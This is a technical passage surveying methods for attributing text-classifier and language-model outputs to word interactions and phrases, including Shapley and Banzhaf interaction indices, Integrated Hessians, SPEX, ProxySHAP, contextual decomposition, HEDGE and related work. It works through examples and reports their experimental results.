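For a two-word text, the separate effects of the words plus their interaction reproduce every output, since three numbers are enough to match three free values. They also explain the puzzling word scores of "not bad". A word's Shapley value is its separate effect plus half the interaction, which gives $-0.2+0.8=+0.6$ for "not" and $-0.8+0.8=0$ for "bad". Leave-one-out adds the whole interaction to each word, giving $+1.4$ and $+0.8$, so the two scores together count it twice.

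A positive interaction means that the output for both words is higher than expected from their separate effects. The "and" filter has a positive interaction because it needs both words, and "not bad" has one because "not" reverses the effect of "bad". The "or" filter has a negative interaction because once one word is present, the other adds nothing.

However, the sign of an interaction doesn't identify the mechanism by itself. Suppose "dull" and "clumsy" each lower a sentiment score by 0.8, and both together lower it by 1.0. The words are largely redundant, but their interaction is $-1.0+0.8+0.8=+0.6$. "Not good" is a reversal, and its interaction would normally be negative. Every sign also flips if the output measures the negative class instead of the positive one. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (Patel, Strobel and Zick, 2020) describes the interaction of "not" and "bad" as negative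 in its introduction and positive later. To interpret an interaction, a reader needs to know each word's separate effect and which class the output measures.

### Longer texts need an average

In a longer text, two words can interact differently depending on which other words are present. "Not" reverses "bad" in "not bad", but it doesn't in "not only bad but boring". If $T$ is the set of other words still in the text, the interaction in that context is

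$$\Delta_{AB}(T)=v(T\cup AB)-v(T\cup A)-v(T\cup B)+v(T).$$

A 20-word text has $2^{18}=262{,}144$ possible contexts for each pair of words. An interaction index summarizes the pair's joint effect across these contexts as one number, and researchers have proposed several such indices.

- The Shapley interaction index gives each size of $T$ the same total weight, from no other words to all of them.
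- The Banzhaf interaction index gives every set $T$ the same weight. Most sets contain about half the other words, so texts with about half their words missing dominate the average.
- The Shapley-Taylor index, when it stops at pairs, favours contexts with few other words. Its word and pair scores add up to the whole change from the empty text.
- Faith-Shap fits a function with one term per word and one per pair to the model's outputs, using the weights of Kernel SHAP. The pair coefficients are the interaction scores.

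Patel and colleagues show that the same fit with equal weights for all subsets gives the Banzhaf interactions, so choosing an average also means choosing which texts the fitted function should match best.

All four indices agree when no joint effect involves more than two words, but they can differ when larger groups have joint effects. For example, a rule might return 1 only if four particular words are all present. Any two of those words do nothing without the other two, yet every index gives each pair a positive score, and the scores differ by up to a factor of two across indices. The values below follow from conversion formulas collected in *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025).

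| Index | Score of each pair in a four-word "and" |
|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | 3/10 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/4 |
| Shapley-Taylor, stopping at pairs | 1/6 |

None of these is a mistake. Each index is defined without a term for four-word groups, so it has to assign their effect to other terms.

Patel and colleagues argue for the Banzhaf index. They object that a pair's Shapley-Taylor score depends on the largest group size reported. Suppose a classifier adds $c$ points only when three particular words all appear. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair of those words $c/3$ if the report stops at pairs, but 0 if it includes triples. The Banzhaf score is $c/2$ in both cases (the paper prints $c$, but its own formula gives $c/2$). Shapley-Taylor's zero is also defensible, because the triple's own score already accounts for the full effect.

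Their other argument matters more for text. One program may treat "isn't" as a single token, while another splits it into "is" and "n't". With the Banzhaf index, the scores of the two parts add up to the score of the whole. Shapley values don't have this property, so how the software splits the text can change how much credit a word gets.

Like word scores, pair scores can be identical for different models. Suppose one model returns 1 for a three-word text and 0 whenever a word is missing. A second model returns 1 for all three words, 1/6 for any two, −1/6 for any one and 0 for none. In both models, every word has a Shapley value of 1/3 and every pair has a Shapley interaction of 1/2, although only the second model returns a nonzero value when exactly two words are present. A score for the triple would distinguish the models. For a 20-word text, a list of all words and pairs has 210 scores,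 far fewer than the number of word subsets to which the model can assign independent values.

### Integrated Hessians

Gradients offer a way to measure interactions without masking words. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, start from the observation that an Integrated Gradients score is itself a smooth function of the input. One can therefore apply Integrated Gradients a second time, to the score of feature $i$, and ask how much feature $j$ contributed to it. For two different features the result is

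$$\Gamma_{ij}=(x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\bigl(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta,$$

where $x'$ is the baseline. The method takes its name, Integrated Hessians, from the Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives. The mixed derivative in the formula measures how fast the effect of one feature changes as the other changes. All the entries $\Gamma_{ij}$, including a "self" term $\Gamma_{ii}$ for each feature, add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline.

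Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. These networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and the formula would show no interactions. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace the ReLU units with a smooth approximation when they compute the explanation, which doesn't require retraining the network.

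Two sentiment classifiers disagreed about the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small pretrained transformer, classified it as positive with 98.2 per cent confidence. A convolutional network, an older type of model that looks for short runs of words, classified it as negative with 97.6 per cent confidence. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. In the convolutional network, the method found mostly negative interactions, such as those of "movie" with "not" and with "bad". The pair scores suggest that the models disagreed because only DistilBERT had learned that "not" reverses the meaning of "bad".

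In another review, "painfully" had a negative word score but a large positive interaction with "funny". A third example contained several negative adjectives about the same film. Each interacted negatively with "movie" but positively with the other adjectives, because each additional one lowered the output by less than it would have alone. This is the same redundancy as with "dull" and "clumsy", but in a real model. All three cases are hand-picked, so they don't show how often the pair scores would mislead.

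For "not bad", Integrated Hessians gets the sign of the interaction right but its size and the words' separate effects wrong. With the smooth version of the model used earlier, $-0.2x-0.8y+1.6xy$, it gives 0.4 in each direction, so the pair receives only 0.8 of the 1.6 points of interaction. The other 0.8 goes into the self terms, which become $+0.2$ for "not" and $-0.4$ for "bad". A self term is supposed to be a word's effect without its interactions, but the one for "not" is positive even though the word alone lowers the output.

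### Pair effects from existing word scores

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, call this problem leakage and attribute it to varying both features at once. Their method keeps word $i$ in the text and recomputes its score while masking different sets of the other words. This score replaces the model's output in the SHAP calculation, so the Shapley value of word $j$ is the influence of $j$ on the score of $i$. The separate effect of $i$ is its score when every other word is masked.

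When the starting scores for "not bad" are Shapley values, "not" scores $-0.2$ alone and $+0.6$ beside "bad", so "bad" adds 0.8 to it. "Bad" scores $-0.8$ alone and 0 beside "not", so "not" also adds 0.8. The separate effects are correct, and the two influences add up to the full interaction of 1.6. Baniecki and colleagues prove that, with Shapley values as the starting scores, the two influences always sum to the Shapley-Taylor index for the pair.

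The method works with any word scores that one can recompute on masked inputs. With gradient-based scores, the influence of $j$ on $i$ can differ from the influence of $i$ on $j$. Each word's original score is the sum of its separate effect and the influences of all other words on it. A user who wants to know why a word got its score can therefore look only at that word's entries, rather than at every pair in the text.

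Baniecki and colleagues applied this to Gemma 3, Google's open language model, using scores from a method that passes relevance backwards through the network's layers. In a prompt about a recipe, the single-word scores emphasised "recipe", "vegan" and "butter". The pair effects added a link between "honey" and "butter", which matters because honey butter isn't vegan. In a prompt about a chest scan, the score of "pulmonary" rose when "embolism" was present.

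They also measured how many human-labelled interacting pairs the method recovered. Agreement with such labels shows that the pairs look sensible, but not that they match the model's behaviour. Baniecki and colleagues call the language results a qualitative showcase of a few prompts and say that a rigorous comparison would require measures of faithfulness.

A method can use second derivatives and still report nothing about pairs. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, score the tokens that lead a generative model to its next token. Each token's score is

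$$M_i\,(\beta S_i+\gamma K_i),$$

where $M_i$ measures how strongly attention carries information from token $i$ to the output, $S_i$ measures curvature, $K_i$ is the change in the model's predicted probabilities when token $i$ is masked, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. The curvature term uses only second derivatives within the token's own embedding. It leaves out the mixed derivatives between two tokens, which are the ones that Integrated Hessians uses. In the smooth "and" model, $xy$, the second derivative for each word on its own is zero and the mixed derivative is 1, so the whole interaction lies in the part that HETA discards.

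HETA gives each token a single nonnegative number, so it can't show that "not" reverses "bad", or even that a token counted against the prediction. It may still be a good way to find important tokens. Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 test passages by joining an irrelevant story extract to a science text that contained the answer to a question. On all four language models tested, HETA concentrated its scores on the relevant part better than nine other methods. The test measures how well a method finds the tokens that matter, and a method can do this without detecting any joint effect.

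### Searching for interactions in long texts

A text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Scoring each one separately is impractical when each score is an average over many model outputs. In one timing test, Janizek and colleagues estimated that a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index would need about 1,000 hours to score all pairs in 1,000 inputs with 500 features each. Kang and colleagues put the practical limit for methods that list every combination at about 20 features.

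SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, gets past this limit by assuming that only a few combinations matter and searching for those directly. It describes the model's outputs as a sum of signed terms, one for each group of words $T$:

$$v(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}F(T).$$

The number $F(T)$ is a Fourier coefficient. The classifier's score for the remaining text $S$ is a sum over all groups $T$, in which $F(T)$ is added if $S$ contains an even number of the words in $T$ and subtracted if it contains an odd number. For "not bad", the coefficients are $-0.1$ for the empty group, $-0.3$ for "not", $0$ for "bad" and $+0.4$ for the pair. With both words present, the sum is $-0.1+0.3-0+0.4=0.6$, the classifier's score for the full phrase. The Banzhaf interaction of a pair is four times its Fourier coefficient, which is 1.6 here.

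The "and" weights from the proof about Shapley values would describe the same outputs and are easier to interpret, but they can amplify small fluctuations in the model's output. These fluctuations stay small in the Fourier coefficients. Once SPEX has found the coefficients, it can convert them into "and" weights, Shapley values or any of the interaction indices above.

The search assumes that nearly all coefficients are close to zero, which Kang and colleagues call sparsity, and that the large ones belong to small groups, usually of fewer than five words. This pattern has been observed in trained models but is not guaranteed, and SPEX can fail on a text where it does not hold.

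To choose its masks, SPEX first draws a random table of zeros and ones, with eight rows and a column for each word. Adding the rows in every possible combination, with two ones summing to zero, gives 256 masks. The 256 outputs determine only 256 sums of coefficients, and each sum combines the coefficients of many groups of words that these masks can't tell apart. If large coefficients are rare, many of the sums contain just one large coefficient.

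When a sum contains only one large coefficient, it gives the coefficient's size but not the group of words $T$ that the coefficient belongs to. To find the group, SPEX runs the 256 masks again with the same set of words switched in each, removing those the mask kept and restoring those it removed. The coefficient $F(T)$ stays the same size, but its sign changes only if the switched set contains an odd number of words from $T$. Each repetition therefore gives one bit of information about which words are in the group.

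Some answers will be wrong, because the small coefficients in the same sum act as noise. SPEX therefore takes the switched sets from an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages sent over noisy channels. The pattern of signs serves as the received message, and a standard decoding algorithm recovers the group despite a few errors. The settings in the experiments allowed groups of up to about five words.

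SPEX does all this with three independent tables. When it identifies a coefficient in one of them, it subtracts that coefficient from the sums in the others. This can reduce a sum with two large coefficients to a sum with one, so SPEX continues searching until it finds nothing new. The result is a short formula that predicts the model's output for any set of missing words.

With these settings, a text of 93 to 215 words takes 31,488 model calls and a text of 974 to 1,992 words takes 43,008. The number of calls grows slowly with length, but it is high even for short texts. For texts of up to 14 words, running the model on every subset of the words takes fewer calls.

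### What SPEX found

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX with a DistilBERT sentiment model on 160 film reviews, divided into eight groups by length. They replaced missing words with the unknown-word token. They also tested it with a three-billion-parameter Llama model on two reading-comprehension datasets, HotpotQA and DROP. For these questions, the explained output was the log probability the model assigned to its original answer.

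To measure faithfulness, they masked random words in 10,000 new ways per text and compared the predicted outputs with the real ones using $R^2$. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as good as always giving the mean output, and negative for anything worse. The comparison included Banzhaf values, which score each word by its average effect over all subsets, weighted equally. The column for pairs shows results for a fitted function with a term for every word and every pair of words. This method was too slow for longer reviews.

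| Words in the review | SPEX | All words and pairs | LIME | Banzhaf values | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 16–31 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.68 | −0.25 |
| 128–255 | 0.82 | – | 0.63 | 0.63 | −3.94 |
| 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | – | 0.59 | 0.59 | −17.31 |

One number per word accounts for more than half of the variation in sentiment, even in very long reviews. In reviews of up to 63 words, adding pairs closes most of the gap to a perfect score, and larger groups add little. Larger groups matter more on HotpotQA, a reasoning task. On passages of 8 to 15 sentences, with whole sentences as the features, LIME scored 0.38, pairs 0.63 and SPEX 0.87. Answering those questions requires facts from several sentences, so one would expect more of the effect to be joint. On DROP, another reasoning task, SPEX scored only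 slightly higher than LIME on passages of 256 to 511 words, 0.48 against 0.43.

SHAP's negative figures confirm that Shapley values can be very poor forecasts of what deletion will do, even when they divide the credit correctly.

The main example in the SPEX paper is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Word attribution methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", which makes "fails" look like praise. As in "not bad", these scores assign to each word an effect that only the pair has. SPEX instead identifies an interaction between the two words. Masking "never" changes the model's prediction from positive to negative, which matches the meaning of the remaining words.

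SPEX can also find joint effects between words that are far apart. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem, the thought experiment about diverting a runaway trolley from people on the track. In their version, the trolley is already heading away from the people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still gave the wrong answer 92.1 per cent of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful joint effect of four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". This suggests that the model was responding to the familiar puzzle, though the explanation doesn't prove it.

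In a follow-up, a small Llama model answered the puzzle correctly 11.8 per cent of the time. SPEX gave negative effects to many words in the puzzle's last sentence, which says that the person hasn't stretched yet, and found a joint effect of "you haven't yet". Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8 per cent, even though the sentence contains a reason for the correct answer. The experiment covers a single prompt, but it tests an explanation by changing the input, which most of the other examples don't do.

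### Cheaper searches with decision trees

More than 30,000 model calls per text may be acceptable for DistilBERT, but not for a large language model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number by using another regularity they found. When a group of words has a large coefficient, the smaller groups inside it usually do too. In 20 film reviews, removing one word from a group with one of the largest coefficients left another such group more than 80 per cent of the time.

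Decision trees suit this structure because a tree splits on one word at a time and builds combinations step by step. ProxySPEX masks words at random, records the language model's outputs and trains boosted trees on them. Boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. They stand in for the language model and take less compute to run. An existing algorithm then computes the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, without further calls to the model.

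ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls. Because training the trees also takes time, it was only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for a larger model that matches images with captions. Across four datasets, it was roughly 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than an additive model fitted to the same outputs. It did badly on artificial functions in which groups of five words had large coefficients and the smaller groups inside them had none. An explanation of a real model could miss such a group, and the user's only direct sign of this would be a poor fit.

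*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, May 2026) improved the speed and accuracy of this approach with a method called ProxySHAP. Like ProxySPEX, ProxySHAP trains boosted trees, but it computes the chosen interaction index directly from them. It can use deeper trees because it avoids ProxySPEX's coefficient extraction, which can take exponentially longer as tree depth increases.

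The second change deals with the difference between the trees and the real model. Interaction indices are linear, so the true value $\phi(v)$ splits exactly into two parts:

$$\phi(v)=\phi(\hat v)+\phi(v-\hat v),$$

where $\hat v$ is the output of the trees. ProxySHAP calculates the first part exactly and can estimate the second from the same model calls. The estimate gets noisier as texts become longer and groups larger. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features, or when the number of calls is very large. On the image-caption model CLIP, with 60 to 72 features, the correction made the calculation about ten times slower and no more accurate.

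Across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and the best regression method, often by orders of magnitude. Many of the explained models for tables were themselves boosted trees, which gives a tree-based stand-in an advantage, but ProxySHAP also had lower errors on transformers and other models without trees. It can handle more than 1,000 features. The errors are distances from the exact value of a chosen index, so they don't show which index to choose. Lower errors mean that two people who chose the same index and the same way of masking will now get nearly the same numbers at lower cost.

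### What interaction scores inherit from masking

Every interaction score needs more damaged copies of the text than a leave-one-out score, which needs one. A pairwise interaction needs at least three. In a longer text, an interaction index averages over contexts, and the four texts it compares in each context are usually all damaged. The "and" weight of a five-word group combines 32 of the classifier's outputs.

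Suppose the earlier example replaced "bad" with a placeholder instead of deleting it, and this changed the output for "not" from $-0.2$ to $-0.6$. The interaction of "not bad" would rise from 1.6 to 2.0, even though the model's output for the actual phrase stayed the same. Integrated Hessians doesn't use masks, but it has the same problem because it needs a baseline. Janizek and colleagues say that choosing a single baseline can be difficult, and in such cases they average over several taken from the training data.

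The same caution applies to the $R^2$ figures. They measure how well a formula predicts the model's output when words are removed at random, on average half of them. A formula could score well and still be wrong about the few deletions that leave a readable text. The figures are good evidence that joint effects exist and that SPEX finds many of them under its own way of masking, but weaker evidence about which joint effects determine the model's classification of the full text.

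For a particular pair, a user can calculate $\Delta_{AB}(T)$ with all the other words in the text present. In the earlier 20-word review containing "not bad", this takes four model calls: one on the full text, one without "not", one without "bad" and one without either. The result is 1.6, and the calculation does not average over contexts that nobody would write. The user must already suspect the pair, so indices and searches are still needed to find pairs that nobody thought to check.

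### Two hundred terms for one text

Butler and colleagues found that about 200 Fourier coefficients were as faithful as much longer lists, both for film reviews of 256 to 512 words and for captioned images. That is far fewer than the number of possible groups, and may even be fewer than the number of words in the review. But there is no way to display 200 overlapping groups as simply as coloured words on a page, which a reader can take in at a glance. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that interactions are harder to parse than word scores, and Kang and colleagues warn that going through them by hand can be slow.

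The list is long partly because it uses Fourier coefficients. A single "and" over four words has one "and" weight but 16 Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for every subset of the words, including the empty one. Two hundred coefficients may therefore represent far fewer than two hundred rules. Converting them into "and" weights would shorten the list for a model that works by "and" rules. But no description is short for every kind of rule, and the conversion wouldn't shorten the list for an "or" over four words, which has 15 "and" weights with alternating signs.

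Showing only the ten largest interactions makes the list readable, but the high $R^2$ applies to the full list, so the user no longer knows how much of the model's behaviour the ten explain. Hierarchical methods built on interaction indices instead shorten the explanation by merging interacting words into phrases and giving each phrase one score.

Even a short, accurate list of interactions describes only one review. If it shows that "never" and "fails" interact there, we still can't tell whether the model treats "never disappoints" the same way or handles "never fails" correctly in another review.

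## Phrase scores: treating several words as one unit

A phrase score is one number for a group of words treated as a unit. If an explanation gives "not bad" a single score of +0.6, the reader doesn't have to work out what separate scores of +0.6 for "not" and 0 for "bad" mean together. Researchers have proposed several methods for computing phrase scores, and the methods don't all measure the same thing.

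### Sum, block effect and interaction

Suppose a sentiment model treats "not terrible" as faint criticism and returns these outputs:

$$v(\varnothing)=0,\quad v(\text{not})=-0.3,\quad v(\text{terrible})=-1.5,\quad v(\text{not terrible})=-0.4.$$

Three different numbers could all pass for "the score of the phrase".

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the leave-one-out word scores | (−0.4 + 1.5) + (−0.4 + 0.3) | +1.0 |
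| Block effect, the change when the whole phrase goes | −0.4 − 0 | −0.4 |
| Interaction | −0.4 + 0.3 + 1.5 + 0 | +1.4 |

The word scores for "not terrible" add up to a positive total, but deleting the phrase shows that it makes the classifier's prediction more negative. The interaction between the two words is positive because "not" reduces the negative effect of "terrible", but the phrase as a whole is still negative.

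In a two-word text, the words' Shapley values always add up to the block effect, but in longer texts they may not. For example, if a filter returns 1 only when A, B and C are all present, each word has a Shapley value of 1/3, so the values for the phrase "A B" add up to 2/3. Treating "A B" as a single unit leaves two units, and each gets 1/2. *groupShapley* (2021) distinguishes these two calculations and notes that they generally disagree. With the same masking, their results can differ only when three or more words interact across a phrase boundary.

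The block effect can also be measured in two ways, either by removing the phrase from the full text or by running the model on the phrase alone. In the "or" spam filter, removing A doesn't change the output, while running the model on A alone raises it by 1.

Neither version shows whether the words had a joint effect. The "and", "or" and additive spam filters all go from 0 to 1 when the pair "A B" appears, so all three give it the same phrase score. To see a joint effect, a reader needs both the phrase's score and the scores of its parts, measured the same way.

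### How contextual decomposition splits a hidden state

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, developed contextual decomposition for LSTMs, the networks that dominated language processing before transformers. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time. After word $t$ it holds a memory vector $c_t$ and a hidden state $h_t$:

$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t).$$

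Here $g_t$ is the proposed new content, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ hold numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much old memory to keep, how much new content to add and how much to pass on. Each gate depends on the current word and the previous hidden state, so these multiplications let one word change the effect of another.

For a chosen phrase, contextual decomposition splits every hidden state into two parts, $h_t=\beta_t+\gamma_t$. The first is what the phrase contributes by itself, and the second is everything that involves other words. It carries the split through the network as follows:

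1. The input from a word inside the phrase counts towards $\beta$, and the input from any other word towards $\gamma$.
2. Each gate applies a curve to a sum of inputs. To divide the result, the method averages over the orders of the inputs, as Shapley values do. For two inputs, the share of $y_1$ is
$$\tfrac12\bigl[\tanh(y_1)-\tanh(0)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[\tanh(y_1+y_2)-\tanh(y_2)\bigr].$$
3. The method multiplies out the products between gates and content. A product of two phrase terms goes to $\beta$, and so does a phrase term times a constant. A product of a phrase term and an outside term goes to $\gamma$.
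4. At the end, the final layer's weights $W$ turn $\beta_T$ into the phrase score $W\beta_T$. Together with $W\gamma_T$ it gives the model's exact output, apart from any constant in that layer.

The products of "not" and "bad" belong to $\beta$ when the phrase is "not bad", and to $\gamma$ when the phrase is "bad" alone. Subtracting the scores of "not" and "bad" from the score of "not bad" therefore gives a measure of their interaction.

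Murdoch and colleagues tested contextual decomposition on Yelp reviews and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of film-review sentences in which people also labelled the phrases. One Yelp review contained "used to be my favorite". The other attribution methods scored "favorite" as negative or neutral, while contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative.

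They then looked for SST reviews in which a phrase making up between a third and two thirds of the text had the opposite label to the whole review. They measured how well each method's scores separated positive phrases from negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, plain gradients 0.61, leave-one-out 0.58 and Integrated Gradients 0.33. Integrated Gradients gave negative scores to 87 per cent of the positive phrases.

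That figure is less damning than it looks, because the human label gives the phrase's meaning, which may differ from its effect on the model in that sentence. A positive phrase can push a model towards a negative classification, for example when it sets up a "but". The Integrated Gradients phrase score can reflect this effect because it was the sum of the word scores, each of which depends on the rest of the review.

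The negation test measures joint effects more directly. For phrases such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting", Murdoch and colleagues subtracted the scores of the two parts from the score of the whole phrase. The resulting interaction scores clearly separated negations that made a phrase positive from those that made it negative. Leave-one-out can also produce interaction scores, but its scores for the two groups overlapped around zero.

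### From one phrase to a hierarchy

Contextual decomposition scores any phrase the user names. A 20-word text has 210 runs of adjacent words, including single words, so somebody has to choose which to show. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, automated the choice with agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD). They also extended the scoring rules to convolutional networks.

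ACD starts with single words and combines them into longer phrases. At each step it adds the highest-ranked groups to the display and tries extending each by one adjacent word. It ranks these extensions by how much the score changes. In a toy example, "very" and "good" combine into a strongly positive phrase, and adding "not" then makes it negative.

Singh and colleagues call the change in score when a word is added to a phrase an interaction, but this change includes the new word's own effect. If the outputs for "not terrible" are used as phrase scores, adding "terrible" to "not" changes the score by only −0.1, although the interaction is +1.4. ACD can therefore rank a strong joint effect low when it cancels the added word's own effect.

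ACD's display can still show where a classifier went wrong. An LSTM wrongly classified one SST review as positive. ACD showed that the LSTM had correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative. The error appeared only where the two phrases joined, which a list of word scores would not show.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people tell a good model from a damaged one. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) reports that 11 subjects compared explanations from two models and picked the model they thought was more accurate. On ImageNet photographs, they did better than chance only with ACD. This result concerns image patches, so it is weak evidence about phrases.

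### Why the scores still depended on context

The score of "bad" by itself should stay the same when the words around it change. Otherwise, subtracting it from the phrase's score won't isolate what the combination adds. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019) found in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* that neither method meets this condition.

In contextual decomposition, the fault lies in the rule for dividing a curve. Suppose the phrase contributes 1 to the input of a tanh unit. If the other words contribute 0, the phrase's share of the output is 0.76. If they contribute 1, its share falls to 0.48, because the curve flattens. The phrase hasn't changed, but its $\beta$ has. (The output gate $o_t$ is another route, since it multiplies $\beta$ and depends on every word read so far.)

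ACD handles curves more simply, by applying the curve to $\beta$ alone. But it divides each layer's constant between phrase and context in proportion to the sizes of their contributions, so a phrase gets a quarter of the constant when the other words contribute three times as much as it does.

Jin and colleagues propose to average the context away. Their sampling and occlusion method, SOC, works on any classifier:

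1. Keep the phrase and replace the words around it with plausible alternatives from a language model.
2. Run the classifier on the new text, with the phrase present and then with padding in its place.
3. Record the difference, repeat for other samples, and take the mean.

The experiments replaced ten neighbouring words and drew 20 samples. A second method, SCD, applies the same averaging inside contextual decomposition. For two models, the table gives the correlation between phrase scores and the human phrase labels in SST.

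| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the phrase from the text | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Run the model on the phrase alone | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| GradSHAP (additive word scores) | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| ACD | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| SCD | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| SOC | 0.66 | 0.56 |

SOC is clearly best on BERT, but on the LSTM, running the model on the phrase alone does as well, without sampling or decomposition. GradSHAP, a mixture of Integrated Gradients and SHAP, is additive but still equals SCD on BERT. The human labels are for the phrase itself, not its part in a particular review, so the test favours scores that average over contexts.

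Because SOC averages over resampled neighbouring words, it estimates the effect "not bad" usually has on the classifier at that place in a text. A user may want to know its effect in this particular text. If the review says "not only bad but boring", resampling the neighbours of "bad" removes the words that made the case unusual. Jin and colleagues accept this and describe their approach as treating a local explanation as a global one.

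They also asked people to rank explanations by how much each would make them trust the model. For BERT, SOC ranked significantly above ACD and GradSHAP. Trust is a poor measure of faithfulness, because an explanation that makes a bad model look sensible would also rank highly.

### HEDGE: splitting from the top

ACD merges small units, so an early mistake affects every later merge. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) presents HEDGE, which instead starts with the whole text and splits it where the interaction between the two sides is weakest. It then splits one piece at a time until only single words remain.

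HEDGE measures the interaction at a possible cut with the Shapley interaction index, but masks only the pieces next to the cut. It scores each piece by running the model on that piece alone and subtracting the highest output for any other class from the output for the predicted class.

HEDGE identified "waste of good" as the most important unit of a negative review containing "a waste of good performance". In another review, it found that BERT treated "not a bad" as a unit and classified the text correctly, while an LSTM did not connect the words and misclassified the text because of "bad".

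Chen and colleagues first removed the 20 per cent of words with the highest scores and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. For BERT on long film reviews from IMDB, it fell by 0.41 with scores from HEDGE, 0.34 with leave-one-out and 0.06 with LIME. But this test uses only the scores of single words, at the bottom of the hierarchy, so it can't show that the phrases are right.

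A second test checks whether the words of the most important phrase work as a unit, by scattering them at random through the text. If they work as a unit, the model should become less confident. For an LSTM on SST, the probability fell only slightly, by 0.020 with HEDGE's phrases and 0.015 with ACD's. For BERT, it fell by 0.124 with HEDGE's phrases. Scattering the words also disturbs the rest of the sentence, so not all of that drop comes from breaking up the phrase.

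Nine annotators saw only the top-scoring word or phrase from each of 100 IMDB reviews and guessed the LSTM's prediction. Their guesses matched the prediction for 89 per cent of reviews with HEDGE, 85 per cent with LIME and 68 per cent with ACD. One strong word is usually enough to guess the prediction for a film review, so phrases can add little in this task.

### Integrated Directional Gradients

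Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese (2021), in *Integrated Directional Gradients*, take as axioms that no group of words has a negative value and that a phrase is worth at least as much as its parts together. The second axiom assumes that combining words can only help, which is false for redundant words such as "dull" and "clumsy". The method takes its groups from a parse tree, which divides a sentence into grammatical phrases.

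Each group gets a "dividend", meant to measure its interaction, and the value of a phrase is the sum of the dividends of all groups inside it. To find the dividend of a group $S$, the method accumulates the gradient in the direction of that group along the line from the baseline to the input. Written out, this gives

$$\mathrm{IDG}(S)=\frac{1}{\lVert z_S\rVert}\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the ordinary Integrated Gradients score of feature $i$ and $\lVert z_S\rVert$ is the distance between input and baseline in the group's own coordinates. The dividend is the absolute value of this number, rescaled so that all dividends add up to 1.

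The formula contains no term for joint effects. It adds up the words' Integrated Gradients scores and divides by a length, so models with the same scores get the same phrase values. The smooth versions of the three spam filters all have scores of (½, ½), so each gets dividends of 0.29, 0.29 and 0.41 for A, B and the pair, even though the words don't interact in the additive filter.

In the paper's worked example, "Frenetic but not really funny", the score of each phrase, up to the whole sentence, is almost exactly the sum of its words' scores. For instance, "Frenetic" scores 0.269 and "but" scores 0.137, while "Frenetic but" scores 0.407. Sikdar and colleagues report no quantitative test, arguing that such tests run models on unnatural inputs. They rely on the axioms and on examples, which can't reveal this problem.

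### Words that are not next to each other

ACD only adds adjacent words, and HEDGE only cuts a text into continuous pieces. When other words separate "not" from "bad", as in "not, whatever the critics may tell you, bad", either method can group the two only by including everything between them.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, call this restriction the connecting rule and drop it. Their method considers every pair of groups $g_i$ and $g_j$, wherever they stand, and measures how far removing one changes the score of the other:

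$$\bigl|\phi(g_i)-\phi_{-g_j}(g_i)\bigr|+\bigl|\phi(g_j)-\phi_{-g_i}(g_j)\bigr|.$$

Here $\phi_{-g_j}(g_i)$ is the score of $g_i$ after $g_j$ is removed. The method merges the pair with the highest total and repeats. The scores can come from any attribution method. With leave-one-out, the total equals twice the absolute value of the pairwise interaction in the full text.

One example comes from natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The method first merged "Buffet" in one sentence with "buffet" in the other, and later joined "has a" to "available". Both links join words from different sentences, so a run of adjacent words could not show them compactly.

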